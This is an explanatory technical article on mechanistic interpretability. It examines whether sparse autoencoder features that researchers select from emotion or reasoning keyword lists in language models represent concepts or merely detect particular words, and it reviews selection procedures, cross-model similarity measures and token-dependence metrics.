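# Separating lexical from conceptual structure in keyword-defined feature groups

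## What a keyword-defined feature group is and why its meaning is ambiguous

A keyword-defined feature group is a set of components inside a language model that researchers select with a word list. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its parts compute. Researchers pick words that name a concept, such as "rage" and "joy" for emotion, and keep every component that responds strongly to at least one of them. They then treat the group as the model's representation of the concept, for instance to compare how two models represent emotion. This can be a mistake, because a component that responds to the word "rage" may respond only to the word and not to the emotion.

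### Tokens, activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), for example, splits "Pattern" into two tokens, " P" and "attern". At each layer, the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, which also contains information about the preceding words. Single positions in this list are hard to interpret. For example, Bricken and colleagues found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

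Researchers separate such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites an activation vector **x** as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. For each dictionary entry *i*, it measures how well **x** matches a learned pattern **w**ᵢ, adds an offset, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The results form the sparse code, in which nearly every number is zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each entry's direction **d**ᵢ by its number in the code and adds up the products to approximate **x**. Training reduces the approximation error plus a penalty on the size of the code, and the penalty keeps the number of active entries small.

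A feature is one entry of the dictionary. Its activation at a token is the number *f*ᵢ(**x**), and it "fires" when that number is above zero. The largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the features may miss part of what the model represents.

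### Reading a feature from its strongest examples

An SAE is trained on activation vectors without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. The usual method is to run a large corpus through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and read the top-ranked ones. Templeton and colleagues illustrated their features with examples from the top 20 inputs. In automated versions, a language model reads the examples and writes the label, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) treats the ten highest-activating sentences as the standard number.

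Top-activating examples can make a feature look more specific than it is. In Bricken and colleagues' study of a feature for Arabic script, 98% of the tokens that activated it strongly were Arabic, compared with 25% of those that barely activated it. Templeton and colleagues' well-known Golden Gate Bridge feature also activates weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that the feature's name gives a false sense of security because most of its activations have nothing to do with that bridge. Bricken and colleagues had already given the main reply to this kind of objection, which is that strong activations affect the model's predictions most. That is a fair reply when explaining the model's output, but weak activations matter more for working out what the feature means, because they can show whether it detects one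 bridge or sightseeing in general.

Readers also find patterns too easily. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated the model's own coordinates and in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of randomly drawn sets. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on models with random weights and, in many settings, got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights, the SAE still produced many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature", so a feature can detect a word even if the model has learned nothing about it.

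A feature's label can be much broader than what activates the feature. One feature in *SAEExplainer* (2026) was labeled "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. It activated on the word "Hates" in film titles.

### One sentence, two readings

Keyword selection automates this kind of reading by searching for features that have a keyword among the tokens that activate them most strongly. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for emotions. Suppose a group for anger includes a feature that fires on "She was furious." The feature may detect anger or just the token "furious".

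Both readings predict the activation as long as the test sentences contain the emotion word, as Keeman (2026) points out in *AIPsy-Affect*. Adding more such sentences does not help, because an observation that two hypotheses predict equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds between them unchanged. Keeman adds that the ambiguity carries over to any work that builds on the feature. If researchers strengthen a "desperate" direction and the model behaves differently, for example, they cannot tell whether they have acted on desperation or on the neighbourhood of a word.

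Neither reading is far-fetched. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a model can certainly contain something for a conceptual feature to pick up. On the other side, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, offer a mathematical reason to expect word detectors. They write an activation vector as

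$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where **v**₁ is the direction of a cue that recurs in every example, such as a favourite word, and **g** is random variation over *k* − 1 other directions, which stands for the many ways of expressing the same thing. They then encode **h** with a sparsity penalty λ. Because the directions are perpendicular, the penalty shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets to zero any that is smaller than that.

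The cue's coefficient is *a*, however large *k* becomes. The other coefficients have a typical size of *b*/√(*k* − 1), which falls as the number of ways to express the concept grows. If *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue keeps 0.9 of its strength. The average share of the other coefficients that clear the threshold of 0.1 falls from about 84% with 4 other directions to less than 5% with 400. This idealised example assumes a perfect dictionary and leaves out how an SAE trains. The concept is still present in **h** and disappears only in the code, so the result does not imply that the model lacks it.

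### From exact token to concept

Published features span the whole range from responding to a word to responding to a concept. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found features that fire only on apostrophes or only on "the". The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a response that the two words' shared letters would explain, since their meanings are unrelated.

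Slightly further along the range, some features respond to a word in all its forms. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe one for "act", "acting" and "acted" in *ScopeSAE*. Others respond to a word only in one sense or setting. Bricken and colleagues counted over a hundred features for "the" in one of their dictionaries, each tied to a different kind of text. Features for sets of synonyms come next, such as Zeng and colleagues' feature for "impose" and "enforce". Features for whole topics follow, such as Templeton and colleagues' transit feature, which covers trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, at its strongest activations, is at the far end. According to Anthropic's summary of Templeton and colleagues' work, it responds to discussions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it.

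For the feature that fires on "She was furious", each level makes its own predictions about other sentences.

| What the feature detects | "Her fury was plain" | "She was livid" | "She slammed the door and would not speak to him" | "They rowed at a furious pace" | "They settled the old quarrel calmly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact token "furious" | silent | silent | silent | fires | silent |
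| The word in all its forms | fires | silent | silent | fires | silent |
| The word in its angry sense | fires | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| A set of synonyms | fires | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| The vocabulary of anger and conflict | fires | fires | may fire | may fire | fires |
| Anger | fires | fires | fires | silent | silent |

The first three sentences express anger in different words, while the last two contain a keyword, or words that often appear with one, but express no anger. Real features don't fit the table this neatly, because activation varies in degree and one feature can respond strongly at one level and weakly at the next.

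Assigning a feature to a level by eye is harder than the list of levels suggests. Zeng and colleagues file a feature for "free" under word families, but all three of their printed examples concern free markets, so the feature may detect only one sense of the word. They file the "impose" feature under concepts that span different words, but all three of its printed examples contain "impose".

Estimates of how common conceptual features are depend heavily on how "conceptual" is defined. Human annotators who sorted 100 features for Zeng and colleagues assigned 31% to a single word or word family, 42% to a meaning shared by different words, 8% to patterns of discourse, and 19% to punctuation, fragments and noise. A set of synonyms would be enough to place a feature in the 42%. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test. At least six of ten strongly activating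 passages must share a stable meaning or function, and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, can be enough to explain the activation. In an ordinary SAE that encodes one token at a time, 17.2% of 1,000 randomly drawn features passed. The two figures come from different models and SAEs, so they don't describe the same population, but the gap is a reason not to treat several related words as a concept.

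Some features don't fit anywhere on the range. An expert annotator in *DECODE* (2026) found one that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford". The only exception appeared to be "state", which had its own feature. A feature's level can also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that, for the same model, a small dictionary tends to give a single feature covering all occurrences of a token, while a larger one splits it into several features for different contexts.

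A lexical feature is a real part of how a model handles text, though it is a mistake to call it a concept. A model has to represent the latest word in order to predict the next one. When Cunningham and colleagues removed their apostrophe feature from the activations, this mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as in "let's". They found other apostrophe features for endings like "'ll" and "'t". Such features can also appear under different training methods. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares two families of SAE on one model and finds a feature for "operatorname", a command in mathematical typesetting, in both at 13 layers.

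### Two requirements for a conceptual feature

The table implies that a conceptual feature should keep firing when the same meaning is expressed in different words, and should not fire when the same words appear without that meaning. Ma and colleagues include both requirements in their definition of a genuine reasoning feature, which must be stable under paraphrase and must not fire on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning. Wang and colleagues illustrate the requirements with backtracking, which is abandoning a plan and trying another. A backtracking feature should fire on "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", even though the sentence lacks the usual cue word "wait", and should not fire on "Please wait by the entrance".

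Passing a test is stronger evidence that a feature tracks a concept when the test's wording is further from the keywords. Suppose a feature responds only to the words "furious" and "livid", and only when they mean angry. It would fire on "She was livid" but not on "a furious pace", so it would pass tests that use a synonym or another sense of a keyword. It would fail to fire on a story in which someone slams a door in anger but no emotion is named, which would show that it depends on particular words. This is why Keeman wrote stories that convey an emotion without naming it.

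Meeting only one requirement proves little, because features that don't represent the concept can do it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports a feature labelled as climate change that fires on over 96% of tokens, so it would also fire on almost any paraphrase. A keyword list for hatred could easily include the "Hates" feature, which is silent on nearly everything outside film titles and would therefore pass nearly every test for silence.

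Averaging the two results can hide a complete failure on one of them. Wang and colleagues summarise their reasoning tests with the plain mean of two rates, detection without the cue and rejection of the cue alone. A feature that always fires scores 100% and 0%, and one that never fires scores 0% and 100%, so both average 50%. The harmonic mean, 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*) for rates *p* and *q*, which the same researchers use to score feature labels, would give zero in both cases. Both rates also have to be measured at the same activation threshold, because raising the threshold makes any feature fire less often, which raises its rejection rate and lowers its detection rate.

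## Selecting features by keyword and what the selection already decides

A selection procedure picks each feature from tens of thousands before anyone tests it against these two requirements. The procedure can favour word detectors and can discard the features most likely to represent a concept. Two published procedures, one for emotions and similar categories and one for reasoning, are described in enough detail to show where this happens.

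### From a word list to a group

Lan and colleagues wanted to know whether different language models arrange their features in similar ways. For example, the features for joy, grief and calm may form the same pattern in two models, but rotated in one relative to the other. Comparing these patterns concept by concept requires a group of features for each concept in each model.

The researchers asked GPT-4 for 50 or 100 single-token words related to a concept, then removed words with common meanings outside it, such as "even", which seldom means "divisible by two". The final emotion list has 49 words, from "joy" and "glee" to "free" and "kind". The pruning was uneven, since the list for time still contains "second", "fall" and "present", and the list for nature contains "bark" and "hail".

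Next, they looked up the five tokens on which each feature fired most strongly in passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They put a feature in the emotion group if any of the five was an emotion word. They ignored keywords that were only part of a longer word, such as "king" in "seeking".

In the last step, Lan and colleagues matched each feature in one model to the feature in the other model whose activations on the same text correlated with it most strongly. They dropped a pair if the correlation was below 0.1, if the two features had no top token in common, or if several features had the same partner. They also dropped features with a punctuation mark, space, line break or padding token among their top five tokens. When they applied the punctuation and partner filters to whole dictionaries, typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

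A detector for the word "joy" passes all these filters easily, but a feature for emotion in general may not. Suppose the emotion feature fires throughout emotional passages, with 5% of its strongest activations on listed words and 20% on punctuation. If its top five tokens are independent draws, the chance that they include a listed word and no punctuation is 0.8⁵ − 0.75⁵, or about 9%. If a model had equal numbers of both types of feature, about 92% of the selected group would be word detectors. These percentages are invented, but the bias exists whenever conceptual features spread their activation over more tokens than lexical ones do.

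The punctuation filter is a particular problem because it may remove features that represent concepts. Lan and colleagues introduced it because features that fire on punctuation matched badly across models, and removing them raised the similarity scores. But they point out that a model can gather information about the preceding words at a punctuation mark, so a feature that fires on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may represent names. Similarly, a feature for anger might fire most strongly on the full stop after an angry sentence, and the filter would remove it.

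Matching by activation also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so Lan and colleagues only compared models that share a tokenizer. They tried matching features by meaning instead, but the results were inconsistent. Every match in the study therefore pairs features that respond to some of the same tokens.

### Scoring the similarity of two groups

Once the features are paired, each model has a matrix whose rows are the features' directions **d**ᵢ in the SAE's decoder, with paired features in the same row of both matrices. Lan and colleagues compared the matrices with two measures that are unaffected by rotation.

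Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each matrix to the directions along which its rows vary most, which gives **U**_X and **U**_Y. It then looks for weightings **a** and **b** that make the two sets of features line up as well as possible:

$$\rho = \max_{\mathbf{a},\,\mathbf{b}} \; \mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{U}_X\mathbf{a},\; \mathbf{U}_Y\mathbf{b})$$

The procedure repeats this for further directions and averages the highest correlations. The reduction step is essential for small groups. Without it, 24 features and more than 500 dimensions allow so many weightings that almost any two matrices could be made to line up perfectly.

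Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is stricter than SVCCA, which can stretch some directions and shrink others to find a match. RSA measures the distance between every pair of features within each model, which gives 276 distances for a group of 24. It then ranks the distances in each model and correlates the rankings, without rescaling any directions first.

The table shows results for one pair of layers in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, two small open models, and one pair in Google's Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B. The shuffled score is the average after randomly re-pairing the features within the two groups. The p-value is the share of 1,000 shuffles that scored at least as high as the real pairing.

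| Group | Pythia: features | SVCCA (shuffled) | RSA | Gemma: features | SVCCA (shuffled) | p-value in Gemma (SVCCA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) | 0.00 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) | 0.07 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) | 0.00 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) | 0.01 |
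| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) | 0.00 |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.00 |

Emotions have the highest SVCCA score in Pythia. Countries failed the shuffling test in Gemma, although with only 21 features the test had little statistical power. The two measures can give very different results, as they do for countries in Pythia. Smaller groups get higher scores by chance, so each score can be interpreted only relative to its own shuffled baseline. The calendar and time results are not independent, because the calendar keywords are a subset of the time keywords.

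### What the emotion group contains

Lan and colleagues also counted the emotion words among the top tokens of the 24 Pythia-70m features. "Free" and "pain" appeared for four features each, and "smile" for three. "Love", "hate", "calm" and "sad" appeared for two each, and "kind", "shy", "doubt", "trust", "peace" and "joy" for one each. The other 36 words on the list, including "rage", "fear" and "grief", did not appear.

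The most common keywords are poor evidence of emotion. "Free" usually describes prices, markets or political liberty, "pain" is often physical, and "kind" can mean "type".

The keyword counts add up to 25 across 24 features. Every feature needed at least one keyword to be selected, so all but one had exactly one of the 49 keywords among its top five tokens. A feature for emotion in general should often have several, so this looks more like a collection of features for separate words. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many of the keywords are rare in ordinary text and a feature's other top tokens could be synonyms missing from the list.

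Lan and colleagues reply that a feature that fires on a keyword may do more than recognise that keyword, since its strongest examples are just one indicator of what it does. This is correct. For example, a feature whose top token is "pain" might also fire on "it hurt terribly". But this shows only that the features could be conceptual, and the study does not test whether any of the 24 features responds in this way.

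### What the comparisons rule out

The shuffling test shows that the match depends on pairing the right features. Lan and colleagues also compared each group with random feature sets of the same size, and every concept passed at every layer. This rules out the possibility that any two sets of that size would score as well.

Features that only detect individual words could pass both tests. Suppose a group contains detectors for only "table", "seven" and "green", each paired with its counterpart in the other model. Shuffling would pair "table" with "seven" and lower the score, and random sets of features would also lack the correct pairs. To show that the shared concept matters, the comparison group must contain well-matched features for words with no shared concept. Lan and colleagues suggest testing groups of unrelated keywords, and equally large sets of correlated features, but leave both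 to future work.

We have some reason to expect unrelated words to score well. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) studied embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before it takes context into account. They measured the similarity between every pair of 20,000 tokens in each model and correlated the results across models with the same tokenizer, which is close to running RSA on a vocabulary. The correlations were high among the GPT-2 models. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate vectors for reading and producing tokens, only those for producing tokens matched well.

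Lee and colleagues also used these shared patterns to transfer steering directions from one model to another, which suggests that the alignment persists in later layers. If word detectors inherit this alignment, a group of them would look similar across models even without a shared concept. However, they did not include Pythia and found low similarity among the Gemma 2 models, so this may not explain all of Lan and colleagues' scores.

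Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on the ordinary Pythia-70m with SAEs trained on a copy whose weights were all randomized except the trained embeddings. About 1% of feature pairs remained after filtering, and their similarity scores were very low. This is evidence against the idea that sparse patterns in the text produce the same arrangement of features in any network that processes it.

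The result is much weaker evidence about words versus concepts, because training also affects how a model arranges its features for single words. The comparison covered whole dictionaries, not the emotion group. It also used SAEs trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for those in the main Pythia experiments. Even two of these SAEs trained on the same ordinary model from different random starting points had an average similarity of only 0.376 at matching layers.

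### ReasonScore: adding context and variety

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) looked for reasoning features in a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. They designed their procedure to avoid selecting detectors for single words.

They chose the keywords partly from data. For the same set of problems, they compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with reference solutions and ranked words by how much more often they appeared in the reasoning. They removed words that are common in books and picked ten of the remaining candidates by hand: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". "But" was too common to pass the book filter, but they kept it because earlier research links it to reasoning. They counted "but"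 and "another" only when capitalised, since the lower-case forms mostly appear outside reasoning. As a result, a feature for the start of a sentence will fire on both words.

When Galichin and colleagues prevented the model from writing any of the ten keywords, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. Banning random words lowered it only to 48.6%. The keywords therefore affect the model's accuracy, but a feature that fires on them may still be detecting only the words themselves.

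ReasonScore ranks features by how much of their activation falls near the keywords. Let μᵢ(*D*) be the average activation of feature *i* over a set of tokens *D*. The set *R* contains every keyword together with the two tokens before it and the three after it, and *N* contains all other tokens. The score is

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\,H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i(N)}{\sum_j \mu_j(N)}$$

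Each fraction is the feature's share of the activation of all features in that set. The entropy term *H*ᵢ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten keywords:

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r)\,\log p_i(r)$$

Here *p*ᵢ(*r*) is the feature's average activation in the windows around keyword *r*, divided by the sum of these averages for all ten keywords. *H*ᵢ is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten and 0 if it responds to only one. With α = 0.7, the value Galichin and colleagues used, the first term of the score is multiplied by 0.43 for a feature that responds equally to two keywords and by 0.78 for one that responds equally to five. Galichin and colleagues computed the score on 10 million tokens of reasoning text and kept the top 0.3% of the SAE's 65,536 features, or about 200.

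The entropy term should therefore eliminate a feature that fires only on "wait", but the window partly prevents this. In "Wait, maybe", the token "Wait" is within two tokens of "maybe", so its activation counts towards both keywords. If three in ten occurrences of "maybe" follow "Wait," and no other keyword is ever that close, about 77% of the feature's activation is assigned to "wait" and 23% to "maybe", which raises its multiplier from 0 to 0.36.

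Even when the entropy term works as intended, it can reward a feature that responds to a set of related words. People use all ten keywords to connect or qualify their thoughts, and a feature for such words would have high entropy without representing doubt or reflection. Ma and colleagues similarly object that methods that start from a reasoning vocabulary assume that features correlated with reasoning-style text reflect the reasoning itself.

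The window can pick up a feature that fires on the words around a keyword, but it does not distinguish a feature that responds to a thought from one that responds to a stock phrase. It also does not help with reasoning that contains no keyword. "This contradicts the first line, so the method fails" contains none of the ten keywords, so firing there would lower the score of a feature for noticing mistakes, even though it would show that the feature does not depend on the keywords. Suppose the feature has 0.3% of all activation inside the windows and 0.1% outside, and its entropy multiplier is 0.8. Its score is 0.0014, but it would be 0.0024 if the feature were silent outside the windows.

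Galichin and colleagues then inspected the 200 features by hand and kept 46. They required that the relevant concept be reliably present whenever the feature was active, that the feature fire in a variety of reasoning tasks, and that it affect the model's output in an interpretable way. Their examples came from the same collection of reasoning text, so they could not see whether a feature also fires on "Wait" in a recipe, for example. The 46 probably include both lexical and conceptual features. For one feature labelled as reflection, all four printed passages contain a sentence that starts with "But". For another labelled as uncertainty, one passage contains "That doesn't make sense" but none of the ten keywords.

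Their best evidence against a purely lexical reading comes from comparing two models. They adapted an SAE first to the original Llama model reading the reasoning text, and then to the reasoning model reading the same text. Only 4% of the 46 features were present at the first stage, compared with 60% at the second. If the features only detected tokens, more of them should have appeared in the original Llama model, which read the same tokens. But a feature counted as present only if its direction was close to that of the feature first selected, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that further training can rotate a feature's direction. A word detector could therefore have been present in both models without being counted in both. They also strengthened some of the features while the model was running, but that mainly tests how a feature affects the output, not what activates it.

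### Selecting by label or by output

Some researchers search the automatic descriptions of features instead of their activations. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) used descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, and asked GPT-4.1-nano two yes-or-no questions about each: whether it related to code or mathematics, and whether it related to syntax or text structure. A "yes" to either question was enough to count the feature as related to formal reasoning, so a feature for paragraph breaks could qualify.

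Searching feature descriptions for keywords is fast, and it can find features whose top tokens are not on any list. But any mistake in the descriptions carries over to the group, and a feature can have an accurate description without being conceptual. The features that Heap and colleagues got from random models often scored well, yet they tended to respond to only one or a few tokens.

Another option is to select features by the words they make the model more likely to produce. Each token *t* in the vocabulary has an output vector **u**ₜ, and the product **d**ᵢ · **u**ₜ estimates how much feature *i* raises that token's score. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives the example of a feature that promotes "Food" and "food", which researchers interpret as representing food.

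*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find features for five reasoning strategies. The keywords for backtracking, for example, were "earlier", "previous", "initial" and "back". A feature qualified if at least two of the ten tokens it promoted most were keywords and each had an estimated contribution above 0.1. This left 143 features in one model and 357 in another.

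Fang and colleagues then strengthened each feature to see whether the model used the intended strategy more. It did for 61% and 52% of their features in the two models, compared with 33% and 27% of the same number of features chosen with ReasonScore. Output is therefore a better guide for controlling a model, but not necessarily for finding meaning, because both the selection and the test concern what the model writes. The features may do more than promote keywords, since directly raising the keywords' scores changed the strategy much less often. But what a feature promotes can differ from what activates it. The apostrophe feature described earlier promotes "s", so a search for features that promote "s" would return an apostrophe detector.

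### What to record when building a group

Readers can't see most of these problems if a report gives only the concept's name and the number of features. The following details let them check how much of the result the selection could have produced.

| Choice | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | The source, the full list before and after pruning, and the reason for each exception | Ambiguous words such as "free" can dominate a group |
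| Form of the words | Treatment of capitals, leading spaces, parts of words and words of several tokens | Counting only capitalised words favours features for the start of a sentence |
| Text sample | The corpus, its size and the number of times each keyword occurs | A feature cannot qualify through a word that never appears |
| Entry rule | Whether selection uses activations, labels or output, with all cut-offs and window sizes | Each rule finds different features |
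| Exclusions | The number of features lost at each step, with a list of them | A punctuation filter can remove features that respond to whole sentences |
| Keyword counts | The keywords that admitted each feature | They show whether features respond to several words or only one |
| Inspection by hand | The criteria, the examples shown and the number rejected | Examples from one type of text cannot show what the feature does elsewhere |
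| Matching across models | The tokenizer, the pairing rule and the number of dimensions kept for SVCCA | Matching on shared tokens favours features tied to those tokens |

Repeating the selection with a second word list is also useful. Fang and colleagues did this for the strategy of restating a problem. They replaced "problem", "question", "statement", "reads" and "says" with words such as "asks", "given" and "clarify", and still found the features they were looking for. If an equally suitable list produces a largely different group, the group depends more on the choice of words than on the concept. Overlap between the groups is weaker evidence that they reflect the concept, because a feature for a set of related words could qualify under both lists.

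## Measuring dependence on single tokens and matching for word frequency

The matched keywords show why each feature was selected, but not how strongly it depends on them. Researchers can estimate this dependence from activations they have already collected, without writing test sentences. They can also repeat the selection with unrelated words that are equally common, to see how much of the result any word list would have produced.

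### Four measures of token dependence

Token concentration is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its few strongest tokens. Ma and colleagues use 30 tokens. Let *p*ₜ be the share of the feature's activation that falls on token *t*, added up over all occurrences of that token. Concentration and normalised token entropy are then

$$C_{30} = \sum_{t \in T_{30}} p_t, \qquad H_{\mathrm{norm}} = -\frac{1}{\log V}\sum_{t} p_t \log p_t$$

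The set *T*₃₀ contains the 30 tokens with the highest average activation among those that occur at least five times. The entropy uses all *V* tokens on which the feature fires. It is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 1 if the activation is spread evenly over all *V*.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* uses two other measures, both based on the 20 strongest entries in a feature's list of top tokens. The gap ratio is (*v*₁ − *v*₂)/*v*₁, where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the highest and second-highest activations. Lexical purity is the share of the 20 entries that are forms of the most frequent word, counting capitalised and inflected forms as the same word.

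The table applies all four to two invented features. One detects "joy". The other fires throughout emotional passages.

| | "Joy" detector | Broad feature |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation | 90% on "joy", 0.1% on each of 100 other tokens | 1% on each of 30 tokens, 0.5% on each of 140 others |
| Token concentration | 0.90 + 29 × 0.001 = 0.93 | 30 × 0.01 = 0.30 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.79 / log 101 = 0.17 | 5.09 / log 170 = 0.99 |
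| Two highest activations | 10.0 and 6.0 | 10.0 and 9.4 |
| Gap ratio | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Entries for the most frequent word | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Lexical purity | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The measures agree here because the example is clear-cut, but each depends on choices that a report should state. For example, if *V* were a whole vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the broad feature's normalised entropy would fall from 0.99 to 0.47.

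A more serious problem with the gap ratio is that it compares the two strongest activations even when both belong to the same word. If the two strongest entries were both "joy", at 10.0 and 9.5, the gap ratio would be only 0.05, and a very consistent detector of that word would appear not to depend on any single word. A large gap is also weak evidence by itself. In the study's simulation of random activations over 20 tokens, the 99th percentile of the gap ratio was 0.77, so the study's cut-off of 0.3 is well within the range that chance can produce.

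Purity depends on how word forms are grouped. The study's feature for "Parks" has a purity of 0.64. Its top tokens include "parking", which shares a stem with "parks" but means something else, and "Recreation", which shares only the topic. The printed values cannot all come from the stated formula, because with 20 entries it gives only multiples of 0.05, and 0.64 is not one.

### What researchers have measured

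Ma and colleagues calculated concentration for the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, in each of 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The share of features with a concentration above 0.5 was 30% to 52% for s1K, a set of difficult mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, and 63% to 78% for a dataset of general questions. The features selected with the two datasets were mostly different, with 11 to 32 out of 100 in common in the Gemma models, so the difference in concentration may come from the features, the text or both. Ma and colleagues also cut each text to at most 64 tokens. If this left mainly the openings, stock phrases at the start of an answer could have raised the concentration.

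In one Gemma model, features were least concentrated in the middle layers, which is one reason Ma and colleagues looked for reasoning features there.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* counts features that respond to a single word. Its strict definition requires a gap ratio of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6 and a top token that begins a word. In GPT-2 Small, 364 features qualified, 331 of them in the first layer. The study reports this as 1.48% because it divides the total from all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer, but the share of all 294,912 features is 0.12%.

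The last requirement, which excludes fragments such as "attern", reduces the count from 4,227 features to 364. But a detector for a fragment is just as lexical as a detector for a whole word, so the 364 features represent only one narrow type of lexical feature.

The number of single-token features found also depends on the detection method. In one family of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the activation-based rule found almost none. The study then compared each feature's decoder direction with the model's embedding of every token, and found 2,872. This second method needs no text, so it is a quick way to check whether a feature points towards the keyword used to select it. It is less suitable for estimating how common single-token features are, because it selects only features in the top 1% of their layer by gap ratio, which caps the estimate at 1%.

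*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses token entropy for a different purpose, to compare stable and unstable features. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They called a feature stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. Stable and unstable features each formed two groups, one with low token entropy and one with high.

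The features in these groups show that higher entropy does not always mean a feature is more conceptual. Stable features ranged from single words and close synonyms to concepts expressed in many ways, while unstable ones ranged from punctuation and formatting to short fragments of words. A fragment that occurs in hundreds of unrelated words can have high entropy even though it has no meaning.

Gerasimov and colleagues also calculated entropy from the number of firings, ignoring their strength. Suppose a feature fires 100 times on "joy" at strength 9 and 900 times on other words at strength 0.1. "Joy" accounts for 91% of the activation but only 10% of the firings. A feature that fires *n* times also cannot have an entropy above log *n*, so rare features score lower partly because they have less data. This affects the comparison because the unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average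 and the stable ones on 0.44%.

Wang and colleagues come closer to testing for meaning by asking whether a surface rule is enough to explain a feature. A language model reads ten strongly activating passages from different documents, without knowing which SAE the feature came from. It classifies the feature as surface-level if a single rule about form, such as exact tokens, fixed phrases, named entities, punctuation or local syntax, explains at least eight of them. The pass rate was 17.2% for an ordinary SAE and 34.8% for one trained on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, where no single token dominates the input.

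The test still lets some lexical features through. A feature that fires only on "furious", "livid" and "enraged" could pass, because no single surface rule covers all three words. The test could also reject a feature for a particular bridge because named entities count as surface rules, even if the feature responds to descriptions of the bridge that never name it.

These figures cannot be placed on one scale, because they answer different questions about different features.

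| Measure | What it asks | Features examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token concentration | Do 30 tokens receive most of the activation? | The 100 best at separating reasoning from other text, in 14 settings | Yes for 30% to 78% |
| Strict single-token rule | Does one whole word dominate the strongest entries? | All features in GPT-2 Small | Yes for 0.12% |
| Token entropy | Over how many tokens are the firings spread? | Stable and unstable features in one GPT-2 layer | Two groups among each |
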